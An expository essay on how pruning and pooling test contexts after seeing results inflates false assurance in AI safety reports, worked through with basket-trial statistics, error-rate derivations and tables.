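# Choosing which contexts to pool after seeing the results: basket-trial pruning and false assurance in AI safety reports

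## What does it mean to say that a model is safe across several contexts?

Before a developer releases an AI model, testers usually try to make it misbehave. They give the model prompts that invite harmful answers, count the answers that a judge marks as failures, and report the failure rate. Most models have more than one use, so the tests cover various languages, types of task, groups of users and software set-ups, and the developer then has to make an overall statement about the results. That statement goes in the model card, a published document that describes the model's test results, intended uses and limits. Medicine has a related problem in the basket trial, which tests one drug in several diseases at once, drops the diseases where the drug seems not to work, and pools the patients from the rest. Statisticians have worked out how much this selection raises the chance of declaring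 a useless drug effective. Whether the same calculations apply to a claim that a model is safe depends first on what the claim means.

Suppose a developer tests a chat model in ten languages, with 50 harmful requests in each. In six languages the model refuses all 50. In the other four it complies with one, one, two and three requests, and the developer leaves those languages out of the summary. In the model card, the developer reports only that the model had no failures in 300 prompts across six languages, and that its failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The count is accurate, but across all ten languages the model failed on seven of 500 prompts, or 1.4%.

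Each language here is a *context*, a setting in which people test or use the model. The 1% is the *tolerance*, the highest failure rate at which the model still counts as safe in a context. Combining the six languages into one figure is *pooling*, and dropping the other four because of their results is *pruning*. A report can also leave out languages for other reasons. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test of two models in ten languages, run by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Some languages had only partial translations of the prompts, and the institutes may have left these out of the headline figures, with details in separate chapters. If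 so, they did it because of missing data, which is not pruning, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell.

The model card was meant to make such things visible. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page document, after several cases in which errors in commercial systems were discovered only once people were using them. They asked developers to break results down by group and condition, with confidence intervals where possible, and to state a model's intended and out-of-scope uses. They also asked developers to list the "relevant factors", on which performance might foreseeably vary, and the "evaluation factors", for which the card gives results, and to explain any difference between the two. Their sample card for a smile detector lists race, skin type, camera and lighting among the potentially relevant factors but gives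 results only for gender and age, with the explanation that the public dataset lacked the rest. Following that example, the developer in the invented case would list all ten languages and explain why four have no results. The longer system cards that developers now release with large models serve the same purpose, and the term "model card" covers them too.

### The hypothesis that a safety test has to reject

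A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. For a safety claim, the null has to be that the failure rate is *at or above* the tolerance. (Whether a rate of exactly 1% counts as safe makes no practical difference.) Rejecting a true null is a type I error. Here that error is a *false assurance*, in which the developer reports that the failure rate is below the tolerance when it is not. By convention, the tester caps the chance of this error at 5%. Holding back a safe model is the opposite mistake, which also does harm but does not give false assurance.

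If the null hypothesis is reversed, so that the model is presumed safe, a model can look safer because it was tested less. Suppose a tester starts from the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1%, and calls the model safe unless the data reject this at the 5% level. With 50 prompts, rejection takes at least three failures. A model that really fails 3% of the time, three times the tolerance, will pass 81% of such tests. With only ten prompts, it will pass 97% of the time.

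Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, gave medical readers the classic warning against taking a non-significant difference to show that two treatments are alike. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* reports that the type I error of this inference can reach 95%. This is because a test at the 5% level gives a non-significant result 95% of the time when there is no difference, and a small trial does so nearly as often when there is one.

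A trial can find no significant difference without ruling out a large one, as a recent biosecurity study shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had large language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (5.2% and 6.6%), and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by about three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. If a regulator had asked beforehand for evidence that models do not double a novice's chances, this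 comparison would not have provided it. Hong and colleagues noted that low completion rates left the trial with little statistical power, and they added a post hoc pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in success.

Drug regulators deal with the problem by requiring positive evidence. In a non-inferiority comparison, the sponsor sets a margin before the trial and succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers safety comparisons, which aim to show that a treatment does not unacceptably increase the risk of an adverse reaction. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends much the same approach to engineers for any claim that a method that uses fewer resources is as good as the baseline.

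Choosing the right null hypothesis does not make up for an insensitive test, however. The European Medicines Agency points out that a trial with little power to tell treatments apart makes them look more similar than they are, which raises the chance of a false conclusion in a non-inferiority comparison. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if its prompts are too easy or its judge misses failures. In the ten-language exercise, Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, because the AI judge often passed these as acceptable.

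Somebody also has to choose the tolerance. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to first fix an acceptable failure probability and a domain of operation, and a statistical test to then bound the true failure rate. They found no such number in any major regulatory framework for AI, whereas aviation standards require a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour for flight control. The European Medicines Agency rules out setting the margin at whatever a trial of feasible size can meet. A developer would be doing the same thing by choosing 1% after noticing that 300 prompts without a failure would be just enough to meet it.

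### What a run without failures can establish

Testers of safety hope to see no failures, and zero happens to be the count for which the arithmetic is easiest. If the true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* prompts produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. Any higher rate would have given a clean run less than one time in twenty, so the tester can reject it. Solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

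*upper bound* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This bound is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples. With 299 clean prompts it is 0.997%, which is low enough to reject a failure rate of 1% or more, while 298 prompts are just too few. If there is a single failure, 473 prompts are needed. The line in the model card is based on the 300 clean prompts from the six languages in the invented case.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, state the principle in a heading: "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". They ran a fault-detection procedure on simulated data with no planted faults, and it raised no false findings in 20 components. The upper bound on the false-positive rate was still 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance they had fixed beforehand, so they counted it as a pass, but they added that it did not show the procedure to be free of false positives.

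The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the failure rate that can be tolerated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A run with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.57%, which is good evidence against a rate of 1%. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model failing at that rate would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

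These figures are too optimistic for most real tests, because the prompts are rarely independent. Test writers produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will tend to handle the others well. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses within a template. In one of Kaur's examples, with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 prompts of the invented case would then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1.9% instead of 1%. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If users ask for other things, or ask in other ways, a test with no failures doesn't bound the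 model's failure rate on those prompts, unless the developer can give some reason why the two sets of prompts resemble each other.

### Three claims that share a sentence

"The model is safe across these languages" is ambiguous. A developer could mean that the model is safe in at least one of them, that it is safe on average, or that it is safe in each. Write *pᵢ* for the failure rate in context *i* and *t* for the tolerance:

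| Claim | What it asserts | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| At least one context | some *pᵢ* is below *t* | every *pᵢ* is at or above *t* (the global null) |
| Pooled | the average of the *pᵢ* is below *t* | the average is at or above *t* |
| Every context | all *pᵢ* are below *t* | at least one *pᵢ* is at or above *t* |

An every-context claim implies the pooled claim, and the pooled claim implies that at least one context is safe. Neither implication runs backwards.

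A developer who tests a model in ten contexts and then points to whichever did well is in effect claiming that it is safe in at least one of them, which few developers would set out to show. Testing more contexts makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If the model is exactly at the tolerance in every context and the tests are independent, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive among all the contexts tested the *family-wise error rate*, and keeping it at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test.

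The line in the invented model card supports at most a pooled claim. If the developer had chosen the six languages before testing, 300 clean prompts would put the average failure rate below 1%. The formula still holds if failure rates differ between languages, because unequal rates make a clean run no more likely than equal rates with the same average. This average gives each language the same weight because each was tested with fifty prompts. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, object that a simple average treats every task as equally important, and that evaluators seldom explain the choice. If nine in ten users write in one language, the failure rate users encounter may be quite different from the average over languages.

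The same data are weak evidence for a claim about every context. Fifty clean prompts in one language put the failure rate there below 5.8%, a bound nearly six times the tolerance. A model that failed 5% of the time in one of the six languages and never in the other five would have an average failure rate of 0.83%, so the pooled claim would be true. But someone who uses the model in that language has probably read the sentence as a promise about that language.

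### When every context has to pass

A developer who claims that a model is safe in every one of ten contexts does not need to correct for running ten tests, as long as the developer fixes the list of contexts in advance. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1982, worked this out for manufactured goods. Upholstery fabric has to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, and the buyer wants only a small risk of accepting a fabric that misses any of them. The buyer therefore tests each standard separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. This is called an *intersection–union test* because the null hypothesis is a union (the fabric misses at least one standard) and the buyer rejects it only in the intersection of the individual passes,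 when the fabric has passed every test.

Suppose the every-context claim is false because the model's failure rate in one language, say Korean, is at or above the tolerance. A false assurance requires the model to pass in all ten languages, including Korean. The chance of that can be no larger than the chance of passing in Korean alone, which the Korean test limits to 5%. The ten tests need not be independent. The error comes closest to 5% when the failure rate is exactly at the tolerance in one context and so low in the others that the model is almost certain to pass them. If the failure rate is too high in several contexts, the chance of passing in all of them is usually much smaller. Adding contexts therefore makes an every-context claim harder to pass, whereas it gives an at-least-one claim more chances to pass by luck.

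This standard can reject models whose failure rates are well below the tolerance. If a test covers ten languages with 299 prompts in each, a tolerance of 1% and no failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every language will pass all 2,990 prompts only 5% of the time. At 0.01%, it will pass 74% of the time. Larger samples that allow a few failures would pass such models more often, but they cost more, and a developer who sees a single failure in one language may prefer to drop that language from the list.

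Zhu and Chang guard against this in their protocol by fixing the rule for leaving cases out before the run, and by reporting results both for the cases they scored and for all the cases they had scheduled. Berger's guarantee depends on a similar precaution. The proof assumes that a bad context is already on the list and limits how often it can pass. If the results decide the list, bad contexts that fail their tests are dropped from the claim, and the only ones left are those that passed by luck.

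## How does a basket trial prune and pool, and how is its error rate corrected?

In a basket trial with pruning, the results decide which diseases or tumour types are pooled, and the investigators set a stricter final test to allow for this. They accept this complication because patients are scarce. Oncologists used to classify tumours mainly by organ and tissue, but many newer drugs act on a particular mutation or protein (a *biomarker*), which may occur in a small share of lung cancers, bowel cancers and others. Beckman, Antonijevic and colleagues (2016) note in *Adaptive Design for a Confirmatory Basket Trial in Multiple Tumor Types* that dividing common cancers by molecular type creates rare diseases. It is hard to find enough patients with any one of these diseases, but if the same biomarker occurs in several cancers, investigators can enrol everyone who has it in a single trial. *Evaluating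 Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies* gives this feasibility as the key advantage of basket trials. Each disease or tumour type in the trial is an *indication*, the counterpart of a context in a safety test.

Pooling also reduces the number of patients needed. Suppose a conventional trial needs 400 patients to detect an effect of a given size. If the drug has that effect in each of *k* indications, the pooled test needs only 400 patients in total, while separate trials would need 400 each. *Efficiency of a Randomized Confirmatory Basket Trial Design* (He, Ren and colleagues) describes this *k*-fold gain as the ideal case. In practice the gain is smaller, because a drug that works in one indication may fail in another.

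The first cancer basket trial to support regulatory approvals did not pool results across diseases. It tested imatinib, a highly successful leukaemia drug, in 186 patients with 40 different malignancies and had no control group. Ten of 12 patients with a rare skin tumour responded, as did one of five with a mast cell disorder. Regulators considered these results alongside other trials and case reports, and approved the drug for four of the diseases. Few drugs have effects large enough to be approved on so little data. The oncologist Robert Beckman and the statistician Cong Chen wanted a design for drugs with smaller effects, using randomised control groups and a proper test at the end.

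Pooling is risky because a drug's effect may differ between indications. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* gives the example of a basket trial in which 42% of the lung cancer patients responded to vemurafenib, a drug for cancers with mutations in the BRAF gene. Beckman and Chen (2017), in *Design Concept for a Confirmatory Basket Trial*, point out that the drug works in melanoma but not in bowel cancer with the same mutation. Nobody predicted this, and researchers only later identified the feedback loops that make bowel tumours resistant. A pool with many bowel cancer patients could have made a useful drug look useless. Investigators therefore want to remove such indications before the final test, but they may be able to recognise them only from the trial's own results.

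### The trial step by step

Chen, Beckman and colleagues published their phase 3 design in 2016. (Phase 3 trials are the large ones on which regulators usually base approval.) The investigators plan for *n* patients in each of *k* indications, and assign half of each group to the drug and half to a control treatment. The trial then runs as follows.

1. When a fraction *t* of the planned data is in, often half, the investigators test each indication separately. They keep it if its one-sided p-value is below a threshold αₜ, and otherwise prune it.
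2. They may give the places intended for the pruned indications to the survivors.
3. At the end they pool the surviving indications, including the patients already counted in step 1, and carry out one test at the adjusted level α*. If it is significant, the trial is positive.

The interim threshold is usually lax. With αₜ at 0.3, an ineffective drug passes in 30% of indications, but an effective one rarely fails by chance. Even after a positive trial, a regulator may refuse approval for an indication whose own results are inconsistent with the rest.

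The second step has three versions, which Chen and colleagues label D1, D2 and D3. Under D1 the survivors get no extra patients. Under D2 they get enough to bring the final pool back to the size originally planned for the whole trial. Under D3 they get only the places that the pruned indications had not yet used, so that the trial as a whole keeps its planned size. Suppose there are six indications with 100 patients planned for each, and the investigators prune three of them halfway:

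| Version | Final patients per surviving indication | Patients in the pool | Patients in the whole trial | Share of a survivor's final data already seen at the interim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 100 | 300 | 450 | 50% |
| D2 | 200 | 600 | 750 | 25% |
| D3 | 150 | 450 | 600 | 33% |

Beckman and Chen compared these versions with a trial that pools all six indications without pruning, planned for 200 events (deaths, for example). In their comparison, the drug cuts the event rate by 40% where it works. If it works in all six indications, pruning gains nothing. The unpruned trial and D2 both have a 95% chance of a positive result, and D1 has an 85% chance because pruning discards some of its patients. If the drug works in only three, the unpruned trial succeeds 44% of the time and D2 succeeds 68% of the time, though its expected size rises from 200 events to 240. D3 reaches 61% without enlarging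 the trial.

### The error under the global null

The design is useless if it too often finds an effect that does not exist. In *Design Concept for Confirmatory Basket Trial Interview with Bob Beckman*, an interview with the software company Cytel, Beckman uses sugar water to illustrate the problem. Suppose investigators test sugar water in five diseases, drop the two where it seems to do worst, and pool the other three. The question is how often the trial will show that sugar water cures cancer. The type I error that Chen and colleagues control is a positive pooled test when the treatment works in no indication (the global null here).

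Rejecting the global null means only that the drug is active, according to Chen's (2020) course slides, *Statistical Designs and Strategies for Oncology Drug Development*. This supports the claim "at least one context" in the earlier table and nothing stronger. Statisticians call this limited guarantee *weak control*, which *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) defines as control in the global null scenario only. Beckman (2018) lists it as a limitation in a later version of *Design Concept for a Confirmatory Basket Trial*, and He and colleagues add a separate check on each surviving indication for regulators who want more than weak control.

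To calculate the error, write Xᵢ for the interim test statistic of indication *i*, and Yᵢ for its statistic at the end of the trial. Both are on a standard scale: if the drug does nothing, each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and higher values favour the drug. Write z(*a*) for the cut-off that such a statistic exceeds with probability *a*, so that z(0.025) is 1.96. An indication survives if Xᵢ is above z(αₜ). If *m* indications survive, the pooled statistic is

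Vₘ = (Y₁ + … + Yₘ) / √*m*

and the trial is positive if Vₘ is above z(α*).

Now take one particular set of *m* survivors. For this set to produce a false positive, three things have to happen together: every member passes the interim test, every other indication fails it, and the pooled statistic exceeds its cut-off. The failures of the other *k* − *m* indications are independent of the rest, and each has probability 1 − αₜ. The probability for this set is therefore

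P(X₁ > z(αₜ), …, Xₘ > z(αₜ), Vₘ > z(α*)) × (1 − αₜ)^(*k* − *m*)

When the indications are of equal size, every set of *m* survivors has the same probability, and there are C(*k*, *m*) such sets, the number of ways of choosing *m* things from *k*. The overall error is the sum over every possible number of survivors:

α = Σ C(*k*, *m*) × P(X₁ > z(αₜ), …, Xₘ > z(αₜ), Vₘ > z(α*)) × (1 − αₜ)^(*k* − *m*), for *m* = 1 to *k*

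The sum starts at one because a trial with no survivors has nothing to pool and cannot be positive.

*Randomized Basket Trial with an Interim Analysis (RaBIt)* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces these equations and extends them to indications of unequal size. (The second author is Desmond Chen, not Cong Chen.) Equation 4 in that paper reverses the inequality for the pruned indications, as if they too had passed. The next line of the derivation correctly treats them as failures, as does equation 11, the corresponding step of the power calculation.

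The probability in the formula would be simple if the interim and pooled statistics were independent, but they share patients. Let *f* be the share of a survivor's final data that the investigators had already seen at the interim. The final statistic is then a weighted mixture of the interim statistic and an independent one from the new patients:

Yᵢ = √*f* × Xᵢ + √(1 − *f*) × (the new patients' statistic)

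The correlation between Xᵢ and Yᵢ is thus √*f*. Since Yᵢ is one of *m* equal parts of the pooled statistic, the correlation between Xᵢ and Vₘ is √(*f*/*m*). Under D1, *f* is simply *t*. Under D2 and D3 it is smaller, because the survivors gain patients after the interim. Putting in the sample sizes gives the three correlations that He and colleagues list:

- D1: √(*t*/*m*)
- D2: √(*t*/*k*)
- D3: √(*t*/(*mt* + *k*(1 − *t*)))

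With these correlations, a computer can evaluate each term as a multivariate normal probability. No formula gives α* directly, so the statistician tries a value, computes the sum, and adjusts the value until the sum equals the target, which in phase 3 trials is usually a one-sided error of 2.5%.

### Cherry-picking and futility

Pruning affects the error rate in two opposite ways. Under the global null, indications that survive the interim test do so by luck, and including their lucky results in the final pool raises the error rate. Beckman calls this cherry-picking "random high bias". But some trials lose all their indications at the interim and stop, including a few that would have produced a false positive if they had continued. Statisticians call this a *futility* stop, and it lowers the error rate.

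With only one indication, there is nothing to choose between, and a final test at 2.5% has an error of at most 2.5% because a false positive must pass both the interim and final tests. With two indications, the investigators can choose between them, so cherry-picking can affect the error rate. For this case, Patel and colleagues give an α* of 1.43% under D2, with an interim test at 0.3 halfway through the trial. The sum used to calculate it has only two terms, so it is easy to examine.

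| Indications left after the interim | How often this happens | False positives in such trials, pooled test at 2.5% | False positives in such trials, pooled test at 1.43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 42% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Both | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| All trials together | 100% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

Without an adjustment, the trial's error rate would be 4.1% instead of 2.5%. The rate is much higher among trials that reach the final test, and highest when both indications survive, because the final test then includes lucky interim results from both. The overall rate is lower because nearly half of all trials stop at the interim. The adjusted level brings the average error across the rows to 2.5%, but not the error in each row.

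With three indications and the same settings, all three drop out only 34% of the time, and an unadjusted test would have an error rate of about 5.5%. Patel and colleagues find that α* must be lowered to 1.00%, two fifths of the target.

Pruning sometimes allows a looser final test. In one design that He and colleagues simulated, with five indications, D2 and a strict interim threshold of 0.05, α* is 0.0278, slightly looser than the 0.025 target. Cherry-picking greatly inflates the pooled test's error in this design. Under the global null, the test gives a false positive about 9% of the time if one indication survives and about 25% if two survive. But all five indications fail the interim test 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and another 20% of trials have just one survivor. So few trials reach the pooled test that the overall error would be only 2.3% without adjustment, and He and colleagues can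 therefore relax the final threshold a little.

The balance can shift quickly when the threshold changes. In another of the same group's designs with five indications, the interim threshold is 0.15 and the extra patients follow D3. The chance that all five fail is now only 44%, and α* is 0.0071, about a quarter of what it was. For three indications under D3, α* falls from 0.0101 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.0089 at 0.35, then rises very slightly to 0.0090 at 0.4. If the threshold were 1, nothing would drop out and α* would be back at 0.025. Beckman and Chen say that α* falls as the number of indications rises, but that its relation to the interim threshold is "complicated". A sponsor therefore has to calculate the right penalty and can't guess it from how severe the pruning is.

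### How much of the data serves twice

The size of the penalty also depends on how much the data used to choose the indications overlap with the data in the final test. If the investigators prune using an earlier trial, or results from a similar drug, there is no overlap. The correlation between the pruning statistic and the pooled one is then zero, and the error is α* multiplied by the chance that at least one indication survives. This can't be more than α*, so there is no penalty, and the investigators can run the pooled test at the full 2.5%. Beckman and Chen therefore recommend using outside data for as much of the pruning as possible.

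Two designs in Chen's course slides show the effect of more overlap between the interim and final data. Both are for trials of five tumour types without control groups, assume that 10% of patients would respond even if the drug were useless, and hold the overall error at 5%. In the first design, a tumour type stays in if at least two of its first nine patients respond, and it ends with 33 patients. In the second, at least three of the first 18 must respond, and the tumour type ends with 25. A useless drug has a similar chance of passing the interim in both designs, 23% and 27%. But the interim patients make up about a quarter of the final data in the first design and nearly three quarters in the second. The pooled test has to use a significance level of 1.9% in the first and 0.9% in the second, and most of the difference presumably comes from the overlap. If no new patients arrived after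 the interim, the choice of tumour types and the final claim would rest on the same results.

Overlap probably also explains why Patel and colleagues found that α* is less strict when indications are unequal in size. For two indications, it rises from 0.0143 with 75 patients in each to 0.0192 with ten in one and 140 in the other. They needed α* for unequal groups because they were planning a trial of psilocybin for obsessive-compulsive disorder, body dysmorphic disorder and anorexia nervosa, and expected to recruit patients with body dysmorphic disorder at only half the rate of the others. They estimated that dividing 150 patients in proportion to the rate of recruitment, instead of waiting to fill equal groups, would shorten the trial from 61 months to about 44 with almost no loss of power.

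This probably happens because, when the group of ten passes the interim test alone, D2 expands it to 150, so the five patients seen at the interim hardly affect the final result. When the group of 140 passes, with or without the small one, the trial is close to the case of a single indication, where there are no indications to choose between. Patel and colleagues instead suggest that a larger group is less likely to be pruned by mistake, and that a small one is likely to drop out. That cannot be the reason, because α* is calculated on the assumption that the drug works nowhere, so every indication has the same probability of passing the interim test, 30% here, whatever its size.

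### What the penalty costs in a realistic trial

Beckman and Chen work through a cancer trial with six tumour types and 110 patients planned for each. Investigators prune on *progression-free survival*, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, because it shows an effect earlier than deaths alone. The pooled test then uses overall survival in 660 patients, topped up under D2, with about 430 deaths. Beckman and Chen assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two measures, so the interim results predict the final ones less well than if both tests used the same measure. Even so, the pooled test must use a significance level of 0.8% instead of 2.5%. For a positive result, the observed death rate on the drug must be no higher than about 79% of the rate on the control treatment. If the drug truly reduces the death rate to 70% of the control rate, the trial has about a 90% chance of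 success.

The penalty more than halves the error permitted in the final test, but the design could still lead to approval in six diseases with roughly as many patients as one ordinary phase 3 trial. The penalty is clearly worth accepting if the six indications are well chosen and the drug works equally well in all of them, but those are favourable assumptions.

There is little practical experience to compare with such calculations. Kasim, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *Basket trials in oncology*, reviewed 146 basket trials, of which 141 were in phase 1 or 2 and five were phase 2/3. None of the phase 1b or phase 2 trials had a randomised control group. Randomisation is rarely feasible, according to the review *Basket Trials*, partly because standard treatments differ between diseases. Nine of the 41 statistical papers that Kasim and colleagues found on basket trials propose some form of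 pruning and pooling, but only two of these methods came with publicly available software. Of 32 completed trials, eight reported only the pooled response rate. The evidence that α* holds the error at its target is therefore mathematical, and it is good evidence as long as the investigators run the trial as it was modelled.

### A rule that binds

The calculation counts every trial that stops at the interim as one with no false positive, so those trials must actually stop. In the design with five indications, an interim threshold of 0.05 and a final test at 2.78%, suppose that all five indications fail at the interim. The sponsor, having already spent a great deal of money, decides that the threshold was too harsh and runs the trial to the end with all five in the pool. If sponsors always did this, the error rate would be about 3.5% instead of 2.5%. To allow for it in advance, they would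 have to set α* at about 1.9%, which is stricter than the 2.5% target, instead of 2.78%, which is looser.

For this reason, Beckman and Chen insist that the rules for pruning and for the penalty be in place before the trial begins. But regulators may sometimes want rules that leave room for judgement. An investigator may have good medical reasons for continuing with an indication that narrowly missed its threshold, or for dropping one that passed. In its comments on ICH E20, a draft international guideline for trials that change partway through, the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge observed that the draft seems to prefer non-binding rules throughout without saying clearly why. It asked for simulations of how departures from the planned rule could affect a trial, similar to the checks statisticians already make on the error rate and power when a futility rule is non-binding. A sponsor can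 keep the freedom to depart from the rule by calculating α* without the credit for stopping and accepting the stricter test that results.

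## How much false assurance arises when the same results choose the contexts and support the claim?

In a basket trial, the indications that survive the interim test go on to recruit new patients, so the lucky results that helped them survive are only part of the final data. A developer who tests a model once, drops the contexts where it did badly and pools the rest adds no new results. In the basket-trial calculation, *f* is the share of the final data that the investigators had already seen when they made their choice, so here *f* is 1. With complete overlap the error is easier to calculate, and it can be far above 5%.

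### A pooled test on languages at the tolerance

Suppose a developer tests a model in two languages, and its true failure rate equals the tolerance in both. Any claim that the rate is below the tolerance is then false. The developer keeps each language in which the observed failure rate is below the tolerance, pools what is left, and tests the pool at level α. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the standardized results for the two languages, with higher values for fewer failures. The developer then keeps a language if its Z is above 0. With enough independent prompts, each Z is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

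A quarter of the time, both languages look worse than the tolerance and the developer has nothing to report. Half the time, only one looks better, and the pooled test uses that language alone. The chance that Z₁ exceeds the cut-off z(α) while Z₂ is below 0 is α/2. The chance is the same with the languages swapped, so this case adds α to the error.

In the remaining quarter of cases both languages survive, and the pooled statistic is V = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2. Let D = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2, which is independent of V and also standard normal. Both Zs are positive exactly when V is larger than the absolute value of D. The chance that both languages survive and the pooled test then gives a false positive is therefore

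∫ φ(v) × (2Φ(v) − 1) dv, from v = z(α) to infinity,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The integrand is the derivative of Φ² − Φ, which is 0 at infinity and −α(1 − α) at the cut-off, so the integral is α − α². Adding the two contributions gives

error = α + (α − α²) = 2α − α²

At a nominal error rate of 5%, the rate of false assurance is 9.75%. This equals 1 − 0.95², the chance that at least one of two independent tests would pass by mistake, so pooling only the languages that survive pruning protects the reader no better than reporting whichever language did best.

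If the developer uses the first results only to choose the languages, and collects fresh data for the pooled test, the error is 5% whenever there is something to test. That happens three quarters of the time, so the overall error is 3.75%. For more than two languages, the basket-trial sum gives the error, with a threshold of 0.5 and *f* equal to 1:

| Languages tested, all at the tolerance | False assurance if the same results choose and test | False assurance if fresh data test the pool |
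|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 26% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 55% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 90% | 5.0% |

The error grows because the lucky results all point the same way. A language that survives by chance looks better than the tolerance by 0.8 standard errors on average. With ten languages, about five survive, and pooling five results of that size gives a statistic of about 0.8 × √5, or 1.8, which is above the 5% cut-off of 1.645. Pooling makes a small, consistent difference easier to detect, whether it is real or due to luck.

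These figures count no error when a developer reports nothing. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) do the same in *Chiseling*, where they look for groups of patients who benefit from a treatment. They define the type I error as the chance that the analyst reports a group whose true average is not above the cut-off, so an analyst who reports no group has made no error. Readers of model cards, however, see only the claims developers make. In the two-language example, the developer runs a pooled test 75% of the time, and 13% of those tests give a false assurance.

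Adding new prompts to the old ones removes only part of the extra error. If the developer doubles the number of prompts in each surviving language and pools old and new results, the error for two languages falls from 9.75% to about 8.7%. Even with nine new prompts for every old one, it is still about 6%, and the developer would do better to set aside the old results, which are then only a tenth of the data. Alternatively, the developer can keep the old results and use a stricter test, as basket trials do with α*. With no new data, the significance level would have to be 2.5% for two languages and about 0.2% for ten.

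### A list of the languages that passed

Many developers would rather make a claim about each language than about an average. Take a developer who tests twenty languages with 300 prompts each, and lists those with no failures as having a failure rate below 1%. For one language that the developer picked in advance, 300 clean prompts do support that claim at 95% confidence. But suppose that the true rate is 1% in all twenty. Each language passes by luck with probability

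0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 63%.

On average, about one language gets onto the list, and any language on it passed by luck. If the developer had instead promised beforehand that all twenty would pass, the chance of a false assurance would be practically zero, because all twenty would have to pass by luck. Both cases use the same prompts and the same test for each language, and differ only in whether the developer fixes the list before or after seeing the results.

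A true rate of exactly 1% is the worst case, and the risk falls quickly as the model gets worse:

| True failure rate in all twenty languages | Chance that a given language passes | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | 19% |
| 2% | 0.23% | 4.6% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

So a list of this kind protects weakly against failure rates just above the tolerance, but it would very rarely include a language where the model fails at three times the tolerated rate. That should partly reassure a reader who cares about large failures rather than the difference between 0.9% and 1.1%. But it depends on the number of contexts. Combining languages with task types and user groups could easily produce a thousand contexts instead of twenty, and a true failure rate of 2% would then put at least one on the list 90% of the time.

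In practice, some languages will be safe and others not. If the true rate is 0.1% in ten of the twenty languages and 1% in the other ten, the list will contain about eight languages on average, about seven of them safe. On average, only about 6% of a list's entries are false, but 40% of such lists contain at least one false entry. The list's reliability depends on whether the reader treats it as separate claims about each language, most of which are true, or as a single claim that every listed language is safe.

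Fresh data could solve this problem too. The developer could give each listed language another 300 prompts and publish the list only if every language passes again. As with Berger's fabric, a list with any false entry would pass this retest at most 4.9% of the time. When all twenty languages are at 1%, the overall chance of a false assurance is 1.9%, because there is often no list to retest.

### An upper bound that excludes the truth

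The same selection also distorts the reported failure rate. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in each of ten languages, and the developer tests it on 100 prompts in each. The developer expects five failures per language, keeps only the languages with four or fewer, and reports their pooled failure rate.

A language has four or fewer failures, and so is kept, 43.6% of the time. The kept languages average 3.04 failures and the dropped ones 6.5. The model therefore appears to fail more than twice as often in the dropped languages, although its true failure rate is the same in all ten. A typical report would cover four languages with 12 failures in 400 prompts, a rate of 3%. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound would be 4.8%, which wrongly excludes the true rate of 5%.

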